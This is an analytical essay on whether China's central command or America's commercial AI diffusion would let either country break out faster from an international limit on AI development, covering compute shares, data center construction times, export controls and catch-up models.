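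China has treated chatbots as some autocracies treated the early internet, controlling the technology instead of keeping people away from it. Since 2023 the government has required public chatbots to follow its censorship rules. American companies such as OpenAI do not offer their services in China, but Chinese companies have released products that the censors accept, and use has grown quickly despite the restrictions.

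### The AI Plus plan

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through the economy. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to have adopted "intelligent terminals" and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". Earlier programs such as Made in China 2025 mainly set targets for what Chinese firms should produce, while AI Plus sets targets for use, which Ding had accused Chinese leaders of neglecting.

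The plan does not define the percentages. An intelligent terminal could be a phone, a car or a pair of glasses, and the plan leaves open whether the owner has to use its AI features. If officials count every new phone with a built-in assistant, China could reach 90 percent as people replace their old phones, without any change in how its factories and offices work. Soviet planners had a similar problem when they rewarded computer plants for the number of processors produced.

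The official count of AI users is only a rough check on the results. The share of the population using generative AI was 17.7 percent in December 2024, 36.5 percent in June 2025, 42.8 percent that December and just over 50 percent in June 2026. The largest jump, nearly 19 points in six months, came before the AI Plus plan existed and followed DeepSeek's release of R1, a cheap and capable model, in January 2025. After the plan, growth slowed to six or seven points per half-year. Growth often slows once the keenest users have joined, so this doesn't show that the plan failed. But if the recent pace continues, about 70 percent of the population will use generative AI by the end of 2027, and the government could claim success for growth that would have happened without the plan.

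There is even less evidence about firms. The same official report says that AI is making many industries smarter and mentions robots in factories and surgery, but these examples don't show how common AI is or whether it raises productivity. Local officials compete to carry out national plans, as they did with shipyards, and it is easier for them to announce that a city office has installed a chatbot than to achieve a measurable saving. AI Plus has been in force for little more than a year, too short a time to judge a policy whose main benefits should come from firms reorganizing their work.

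### Cheap models and scarce chips

DeepSeek's R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines, which helps organizations that cannot send their data elsewhere. For use over the internet, DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI then charged for its comparable model, o1. The low price matters most to the small firms that Ding thinks are too poor to buy expensive software. By the spring of 2025, more than 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models, and a group of medical researchers asked in the journal JAMA whether this was "too fast, too soon".

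American firms also benefit from Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, because it was good, fast and cheap. Open-weight models thus make it easier for one country to gain from models made in another. They also make use harder to count, since Microsoft's measure misses models that hospitals or companies run inside their own software.

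Even a free model needs chips to run on, and China has fewer of them than the United States. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI chips to production lines, because a country with few lines can still make one excellent product but can't make many or supply a large market. The commentary puts American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, although the shares in its chart, 77 and 12 percent, imply a ratio between six and seven. It argues that the United States can therefore put many more AI systems to work across its economy, even if Chinese models are just as good.

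王 reports that China's computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, or 2,185 billion billion calculations per second, up 177 percent in a year. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual basis for chipmakers' AI performance figures, it equals the capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Agents that work for hours need far more of this capacity than a chatbot that answers occasional questions. China could therefore match the United States in the number of people who use AI and still lag in how much work AI does for them. Export controls would explain part of that lag better than China's politics or its planners would.

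## What sets the speed of an AI breakout?

An AI breakout has four stages: leaders decide to break the limit, officials gather chips and power, researchers develop and train the forbidden model, and the government uses it. Breakout time covers only the second and third stages. A government that already has enough chips running in data centers could start the research almost at once, while one that first has to build a very large data center would usually wait a year or more.

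In 2025 Barnett and Scher listed as an open question how long a country would need to make AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of AI capability. Good data on construction now exist, at least for the United States. Estimates of research time still come from models that involve a lot of guesswork.

### The decision

Authoritarian rule can shorten the decision more than it can shorten any other stage. A ruler who needs no legislative vote can decide in secret within a day. This doesn't shorten breakout time, but it gives other countries less warning because they have no public debate to follow.

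Leaders also have to want a breakout. Soviet leaders could enter the race to the Moon without anyone's approval, but they still took three years to do so. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's policymakers are aiming for the broad use of AI promoted by the AI Plus plan, rather than for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. That goal could change quickly, but the government would then have to take chips away from uses it has been promoting.

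The US government may not need the power to command AI companies in order to start a breakout. American companies have chips, researchers and a commercial reason to build stronger models, so the government could start one by no longer enforcing the limit. It would need to command the companies only if it wanted to merge their chips and staff into one project.

### Chips, buildings and power

Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center at 12 months. A gigawatt would power about a million American homes. Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on a four-month construction record, which the AI company xAI probably set at its first Colossus site in Memphis. That site opened in 2024 with about 100,000 chips. xAI built it inside a former appliance factory rather than on empty land.

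Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. xAI projects 12 months for its second site, Colossus 2, but most large sites take longer. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs about two years, $32 billion and a few thousand construction workers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

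These durations could be off by months. Epoch AI estimates them from satellite images and permits, and assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets a roof unless the cooling or power equipment is late. The estimates also cover only American sites, so they can't show whether China builds faster. Paoli (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that an American AI data center takes about three years to build and that the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend". The emergency hospital that China built in Wuhan in 2020 took about ten days, and Huang has an interest in making American officials worry about delays. Still, a Chinese advantage in construction is plausible.

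State authority helps projects get land and permits and overcome local opposition, and it can give them first claim on electricity. This could save a lot of time. In the cost model behind the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, the wait for power matters more to companies than any other factor. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also reports that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, but that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. An emergency order could remove the permit and political obstacles, but projects would still have to wait for any turbines and transformers that had not yet been made.

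Chips are even harder to obtain by government order. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment accounts for about $30 billion of the $44 billion that a gigawatt of server power typically costs, and a government with land and electricity but no chips cannot run a data center. China could not quickly fix a chip shortage with more money or stricter orders, because its chipmakers lack advanced memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of such memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

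The fastest way to gather compute is to take it from existing users. Gan assumes that an AI company working at full speed uses half its compute for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. If a government moved all the customers' compute to capabilities research, the compute for that research would rise by 90 percent without any construction. Everyone who relied on the service would lose it, and an authoritarian government could probably ignore their complaints for longer than a democracy could.

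Some seized chips are more useful than others, though. A training run needs many chips with fast connections between them, and a government can't easily connect servers scattered among banks and hospitals this way. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so training on them costs more. The terms of the agreement matter too because, as Finke points out, construction could take less time if the smallest data center that the agreement restricts is easier to build.

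### National stock times the share committed

The compute available to a breakout project is the country's stock of usable chips multiplied by the share it commits to the project:

project compute = national stock × share committed

Suppose the leading country has five units of compute and its rival has one. If the leader commits 15 percent, its project gets 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 units. If the rival commits 60 percent, its project gets 1 × 0.60 = 0.6 units, which is still less, even though the rival has taken over most of its own AI industry. The rival's project gets more compute only if the share it commits is more than five times as large as the leader's.

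| Share the leader commits | Compute for its project | Share the rival needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 15% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 30% | 1.50 | Impossible |

Concentrating chips is an advantage against a leader whose chips are scattered among many companies, but it is no longer enough once the leader commits a fifth of its chips. A market economy may reach that share without a government order if one company outgrows the others.

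The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before Plan A by the same forecasters, uses this reasoning to defend an earlier scenario. It assumes that China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national project while American chips stay scattered, and estimates that the largest American project would still have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. The chip estimates date from 2024. The paper also describes concentrating chips as quick when the process starts in 2026 and is nearly complete by 2027, which suggests that even a forceful government might need about a year.

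Doubling compute less than doubles research speed, because some research steps have to follow one another and some experiments are worth less than others. Gan assumes that research speed rises as the square root of compute, so four times the chips make research twice as fast. In the example above, the leader has 0.75/0.6 = 1.25 times the rival's compute, which makes it about 12 percent faster (√1.25 ≈ 1.12). Work that takes the leader 12 months would take the rival about 13 and a half. If speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the leader would be 25 percent faster.

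A difference of 12 percent is small enough for talent to outweigh it. The AI Futures Project argues that more researchers hardly help, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as much top-level talent, supplied by AI systems, makes progress only 25 times as fast. But if speed rises as a constant power of the number of researchers, that result implies a power of about 0.47, so twice as many researchers would make progress 38 percent faster. A government that moved the best researchers from several companies into one team might gain as much from the people as from the chips, provided the researchers worked well under orders.

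### Gan's model of a follower catching up

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* describes how a country that is behind catches up with a leader that has paused. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge transfer from the leader:

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the remaining gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that knowledge transfer closes each month, which is 10.6 percent in the main example. The follower learns quickly from the leader's models and methods at first, then more slowly as the gap narrows and less remains to copy. Knowledge transfer alone would leave about 28 percent of the gap open after a year and would never fully close it, so the follower needs its own research to catch up.

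If *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months. The full model adds growing compute and AI systems that help with research. In it, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader. With the leader's compute, it would need only 4.4 months, even without any knowledge transfer.

The table shows the cases between these two. Gan gives the follower's research speed relative to the leader's, and the compute column follows from the square-root rule. The follower starts six months behind in every row.

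| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Its own research speed, leader = 1 | Share of its initial progress from knowledge transfer | Months to catch up at the start of the pause | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months of pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 7% | 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 18% | 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
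| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The 12 months is an assumption in Gan's model, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that American models were four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The reason it gives is that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Gan then calculated that for a six-month lead to last 12 months, knowledge transfer must account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. In a simpler version of the calculation, it is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month one.

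The 12-month figure is probably too long for an open breakout by a large country. It implies that the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. A rival that has a fifth of the leader's chips and commits the same share of them is closer to the third row of the table, where catching up takes 7.6 months. It would catch up sooner if it also concentrated its chips.

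Gan also gives a formula for a follower that receives no knowledge from the leader. With the growth rate assumed in the model and a six-month lag, it comes to

*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−*d*/12) / *κ*)

where *d* is how many months the pause has lasted and *κ* is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's. We can apply this to the rival with one unit of compute, facing a leader whose project had 0.75 units before the pause. If the rival commits 15 percent of its chips, *κ* is √(0.15/0.75), or 0.45, and it catches up in 8.7 months. If it commits 60 percent, *κ* is 0.89 and it needs 4.9 months. Seizing four times as many chips saves nearly four months.

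Waiting a year shortens the breakout time by the same amount, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and so quadruples in a year. A government that keeps to the agreement while its companies install chips for permitted uses can therefore cut its breakout time as much as one that seizes most of its AI industry. The assumed growth rate is reasonable for now. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. A whole country's stock of compute may grow at a different rate, and an agreement that limited chip production would slow that growth.

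Catching up with a paused leader also doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Gan ran a case in which the follower breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader, but then it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts with three years of accumulated chips and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. The follower gains an advantage only if it can use its temporary lead before then.

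### Secrecy

Secrecy gives other countries less time to respond to a breakout, but it also slows the project. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare to inspectors. New sites of that size are hard to hide because satellites can see the cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the servers at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, draw 170 megawatts, even though the site has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

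If the rival in the example hides 1 percent of its chips and uses only those, its project has 1.3 percent of the compute that the leader's project had before the pause, and about 12 percent of the leader's research speed. Without knowledge transfer, the formula gives 22 months if the hidden stock keeps doubling every six months and 44 months if it doesn't grow. With knowledge transfer and a growing stock, the project would need about 13 months. That is close to the 12 months in Gan's main example, so that example describes a covert project better than an open national one.

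Knowledge transfer makes the largest difference to a small covert project, so the leader can delay such a project by protecting its own models and methods. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of transfer lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Plan A would instead make research public so that each side can see what the other is doing. This would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also give a cheater better methods to start from.

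### AI systems as researchers

The closer a breakout starts to the forbidden level, the faster it goes, because more capable AI speeds up research more. Gan's capability scale runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of this scale as at the bottom. Going from bottom to top at full speed takes 18 months, but the first half of the scale takes about 15 of them. A country that paused at the halfway point would therefore be about three months from the top, and less if it had added chips during the pause. These times depend on the assumed tenfold increase, and real progress may be less even.

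When AI systems do the research, a government gains less from being able to assign human scientists to a project and more from having chips. These systems run on the same chips as their experiments, so a country with more chips can run more researchers as well as more experiments. The square-root rule might therefore understate the leading country's advantage.

The same chips are a danger if an agreement ends suddenly. The AI Futures Project warns that a long agreement could leave a lot of compute outside AI development, and that progress could become very fast once companies were free to use it. Its Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to reduce this danger. Without such a measure, both countries' breakout times would be shortest when they had the most reason to distrust each other.

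### Crash project or general-purpose technology?

The breakout itself is much like a crash project, because the government is its only customer and ordinary firms don't have to learn to use the result.

Nuclear bomb projects lasted for years, which gave governments time to build the reactors and enrichment plants they needed. If the research in an AI breakout takes only four to twelve months, a gigawatt-scale data center ordered at the start will probably open too late to help. The project would then have to rely mostly on chips, power and engineers the country already has. Companies built up most of these resources because customers were willing to pay for AI, so the spread of AI as a general-purpose technology affects the speed of a breakout, even though the breakout is not itself a case of diffusion.

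Widespread AI use speeds a breakout only if it leaves the country with data centers and people it can redirect. A country whose firms all rent foreign models may use AI more than its rivals and still have almost nothing to seize. A country with low use at home could build up a large stock of both by selling AI services abroad. The number of people who use chatbots is therefore a poor guide to breakout time.

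How long the last stage takes depends on the purpose of the breakout. A government that wants an AI system for cyberattacks, or for designing the next AI system, would use it directly and could probably start within days. It would still have to divide its chips between running the system and further research. A government that wants faster economic growth has to wait for firms to reorganize their work.

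## Which argument better predicts a breakout by China or the United States?

In late 2026 the United States had roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the best American ones. A supporter of the command argument could say that China would be formidable if its government pooled the country's few chips. A supporter of the diffusion argument could answer that American companies bought their chips because they had customers to serve, and that the Chinese government cannot obtain as many by decree.

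The table sets out what each argument predicts for the four stages of a breakout.

| Stage | Command argument | Diffusion argument |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | China decides sooner and gives less warning | No clear prediction |
| Gathering chips and power | China pools chips from many companies and builds power plants by order | The United States already has more chips and data centers, because companies found paying uses for them |
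| Research and training | China puts its best researchers on one team | American companies have more experience, more experiments and more revenue |
| Use | China puts the model to government use at once | The United States gains more if the purpose is economic growth |

Nobody can test the first and last rows yet, because no government has faced a limit on AI development and decided to break it. The middle rows are easier to test, since companies in both countries are already competing to gather chips and train stronger models.

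### Chips at home, chips abroad and chips from Huawei

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from Epoch AI. At that ratio, an American project with 14 percent of the country's compute would have as much as all of China. The AI Futures Project estimated the two shares at 75 and 15 percent in 2024, with about 15 percent of the world total held by Google, the largest American holder, and barely 1 percent by DeepSeek. The lower Chinese figure may reflect a different method rather than a real decline. On either estimate, China's total share is no larger than Google's was in 2024.

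These figures count chips by location, so China's total leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, estimates the rented compute at about 1 million Nvidia H100 equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If China's official capacity equals about 2.2 million H100s, the chips rented in 2026 increase its compute by almost half. But a government planning an open breakout could not rely on them, because the US government could press the foreign data centers to cut off service on the first day.

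Chinese factories can't fill the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its flagship chip does about a seventh of the work of Nvidia's B300. By these estimates, Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, mainly because export controls keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the machines that make the densest chips. Huawei plans to compensate by wiring 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but chips that are far apart in such a large system have slower connections.

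### Plenty of power, few chips to use it

China has an advantage in electricity, as the command argument predicts. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, reports in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026) that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. It is also building 39 nuclear power plants, while the United States is building none. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that this expansion could help China narrow the gap in AI.

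State mobilization has so far done little to narrow China's compute gap with the United States. Huawei's site at Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, and satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for it. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, a small fraction of what xAI's Colossus 2 has. Chinese officials could provide the land and power but not enough good chips.

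The AI Futures Project argues that the need for energy follows from the need for chips, so the United States can probably find enough power through 2028, but this argument is weaker for a longer race. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data center more than a doubling of electricity prices would. China's main advantage may therefore be that its new data centers don't have to wait for a grid connection, which will matter more once China has enough chips to fill them.

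### Who pays for the chips

Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and about $9 billion in China. That comparison leaves out most Chinese state funding and the profits that companies like Alibaba reinvest. Spending on chips is a better guide. The AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on chips as American companies did in 2025.

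*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, an Interconnects newsletter article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue to attract further investment. A government can replace missing revenue, as China's did for shipbuilders. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a state plan to invest $532 billion in computing capacity over five years. The 9,800-exaflop target is about four and a half times the official capacity in June 2026. But state money buys AI compute only if someone can sell the chips, so it helps China less in AI than it did in shipbuilding, where China could buy or make most of what it needed.

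### Two months behind or seven?

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones range from about two months to nine months. Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and the best open-weight models are currently Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the release of the first public closed model that scored as high on a general index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 only because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. Moonshot had offered the model online since October 23, and counting from that date would cut the initial lag to 52 days.

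Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities is about three times as long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model at hacking tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier.

Raschka and Barry differ partly because Barry's comparison came out before K3.1 Pro, and partly because it covers hacking rather than general ability. Epoch AI's own figures also show a longer lag in hacking, since earlier in 2026 it put the average lag in general ability at four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested K3.1 Pro, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows the model performing about as well on hacking tasks as an Anthropic model from June, which implies a lag of four to five months. The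 newer model therefore seems to explain about two months of the difference, and the focus on hacking most of the rest.

Even among tests of general ability, results depend on which test is used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier study of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. This suggests that open models do best on tests their developers can study. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that K3.1 Pro was behind only one model at launch on a second index from the company whose scores Raschka uses.

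The lag of open models is also only a rough measure of the lag between countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind in early December, so an American open model can trail a Chinese one. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Companies in both countries may have stronger models they haven't released, and those would matter more in a breakout than any publicly ranked model.

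### How a country with a tenth of the chips stays close

Beijing did not achieve the short lag by concentrating chips, so the lag gives the command argument less support than it appears to. RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a company with less compute can still train a competitive model. The chip shortage still limits how many experiments Chinese companies can run.

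Chinese companies also relied on American chips and models. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and these were vital for training Kimi K3, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that relays reports by The Information and The New York Times. Chinese companies also trained on the output of American models, a practice that Anthropic and OpenAI began to police much more aggressively in September 2026.

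Moonshot denies that this kind of copying explains its progress and credits changes it made to the design of its models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample, because it came out after the crackdown began and was still better than K3. But only about a month had passed, so Moonshot may have collected much of its training data before the crackdown. Researchers at DeepSeek took the crackdown more seriously. According to Parekh, they estimated in October that the gap could widen to nine months, from three to six, if Chinese companies completely lost access to the output of American models.

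A Chinese breakout project that had passed the best American models would have no better models to copy. The lag between public Chinese and American models therefore makes China look faster than it would be in the last part of a breakout.

### Beijing chose the chips but did not pool them

By December 2026 there was no public sign that China had pooled its chips in a national project, as the AI Futures Project had assumed it would. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance were still finding chips separately, and some were competing to rent the same ones. Beijing may prefer competition for now and pool the chips in a crisis, but anyone who expects it to do so quickly is relying on a power it has not yet used.

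The Chinese government has told companies which chips to use. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use domestic AI chips. A year later Beijing was blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones, according to Parekh.

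DeepSeek is the best-known case of the delays this can cause. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next reasoning model on Huawei chips, and that it had failed to complete the training even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and missed a planned release in May. According to the same report, slow data preparation also contributed to the delay.

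DeepSeek then recovered, apparently with American hardware. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on advanced American chips that US companies are barred from selling to China. Hart writes that by September DeepSeek was reportedly planning to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia. By Somala and Bye's estimate of Huawei's chips, these would equal about 80,000 H100s, close to Horinger's capacity.

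These orders make sense as a way to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. But in the meantime they slow the companies and reduce the stock of chips available for a breakout. Beijing could lift the import ban overnight if it decided to break out, but by then no American company would be allowed to sell to it. Central command did speed China's progress toward its goal, which was chip independence rather than the strongest possible model.

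Wang once expected China's "engineering state" to win in the long run, because it has electricity, researchers and a coordinated plan for using AI, and lacks only chips. He has changed his mind over the past year because the compute gap is widening, and because the heads of DeepSeek and Moonshot have reason to fear that the state will crack down on them as it did on Jack Ma.

### What Washington can order its companies to do

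The US government has weaker powers over its AI companies than China's does, and courts can limit those powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which Congress has to renew periodically, was written to let presidents put government orders ahead of a company's other work. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither president tried to make companies pool their chips or train a particular model. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. Researchers could also resign, and the AI Futures Project expects many would if the government isolated them on a secure base.

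Washington finds it much easier to deny compute to others. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to rented chips, but the bill stalled in the Senate. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that does much the same. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export restrictions. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that it took effect immediately. Foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies must identify the end users, and sellers need additional licenses to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

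The US government made no progress through legislation in ten months but acted almost immediately by decree. A democracy can move quickly when an agency already has the authority to act, and a US agency would have that authority if the government wanted to stop enforcing a limit on American companies.

### The published forecasts

The AI Futures Project argues that compute decides the race in America's favor. It doesn't think Chinese talent changes the result, partly because discoveries leak quickly between companies. But if export controls are weakly enforced, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030, whereas it expects strong enforcement to produce a large lead that lasts until at least 2035. It also thinks China will be in a strong position if AI that can speed up its own development doesn't arrive until the 2030s.

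Anthropic also considers compute the most important factor. It forecasts that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington stops chip smuggling, chip rentals abroad and the copying of American models. If Washington does none of this, Anthropic expects Chinese models to stay a few months behind and China to make up for the gap by using AI more widely.

Anthropic sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so it would profit from most of what it recommends. Its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 4 percent of Nvidia's, agrees with Somala and Bye's independent estimate. Its forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead has less support. DeepSeek's researchers, who have good reason to worry about losing access, feared a gap of nine months, although they were considering only the loss of American output and not of rented chips.

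Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks the United States has a large enough lead in compute that it could slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast. The comparison between companies is the relevant one unless either country pools its chips. Parrack also warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal finished models, and that American companies are not on track to protect them from a foreign government.

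Others expect China to narrow the gap or avoid it. Yew and Wen point to power supply, and 佘 points to better model design. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that scarce chips and government policy have pushed Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief, which underlies American export controls, that whoever first builds AI with general human abilities will win. If the last two are right, China may not want this kind of breakout, but they give little reason to think China would achieve one faster.

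### Do export controls explain the gap better?

A third explanation is that China is short of chips because the United States and its allies control the supply, and that neither country's political system has much to do with the shortage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the best chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022.

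The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend about a quarter as much on it as American companies do. Together, these figures imply a roughly 6.4-fold gap in compute (4 × 1.6), close to the sevenfold gap implied by Epoch AI's shares. Without the higher price, the gap would still be fourfold. So if the controls work only through price, they explain less than half of the gap.

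The chip controls probably also account for part of the fourfold difference in spending, because a company that can't legally buy the best chips at any price will spend less on chips. DeepSeek's early success supports this view, and so does Moonshot's success. Both companies built strong models under one-party rule when they could get American hardware. DeepSeek bought a large number of chips shortly before the controls began, and Moonshot rented them.

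Export controls can't explain why the United States has so much compute. Europe, Japan and South Korea face few American restrictions and are mostly market democracies, yet all countries outside China and the United States together received only about 18 percent of the new compute. Markets and elections therefore weren't enough to produce a buildout on the American scale. The large American cloud companies had customers, revenue and investors before the AI boom began, which fits the diffusion argument if that argument is about business rather than democracy.

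The allied supply chain can be credited partly to markets, since thousands of competing firms contribute to it, but it also owes something to industrial policy and one-party rule. Taiwan's government provided almost half of TSMC's starting capital in early 1987, while the island was still under martial law.

Controls and the location of the best factories therefore explain China's shortage better than its political system does, while the diffusion argument helps explain American abundance. The November rule offers a better test. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license, so many may stop serving them by mid-February 2027. If Chinese models then fall further behind, they will have done so without a change in either country's political system. But researchers will struggle to separate the rule's effect from the effects of the crackdown on copying and Beijing's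 own import ban.

### An open sprint

In an open sprint, both countries know what is happening and China loses its rented chips. The table applies the version of Gan's formula without knowledge transfer to the latest compute shares. It assumes that the leading American project uses 15 percent of American compute and that China commits either 60 or 15 percent of its own.

| China's lag at the start | Months to draw level with a paused American leader, if China commits 60% | The same, if it commits 15% | Months to reach what the American project could reach in six, if China commits 60% | The same, if it commits 15% |
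|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 months | 6 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 9 months | 8 | 13 | 13 | 20 |

Pooling chips saves China three to seven months, which is the advantage central command would give it at this stage. But the figures assume the chips are ready on the first day. If China needed about a year to pool them, as the AI Futures Project's scenario implies, the delay would cancel the saving. If compute grew somewhat more slowly than Gan assumes, all the Chinese times would also be a little longer.

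If both countries sprint from the same day, the United States wins in every row of the table, even without pooling anything. If the United States keeps to the agreement and notices China's sprint too late, China can draw level within months. In an open sprint, the United States is therefore more at risk from responding slowly than from slow research.

### A covert project

One-party rule should help more with a covert project, since China has no independent press or legislature to expose one. Outsiders also know less about China's chips. Cottier and Bye's estimate for the Horinger site ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so a hidden stock of tens of thousands could fall within the error of that one estimate.

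Smuggled chips would be useful for a breakout because they don't appear in any seller's records of sales to China. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs about $400,000, those servers would contain around 50,000 chips. Rented chips are much less useful because the foreign company renting them out now has to report who uses them.

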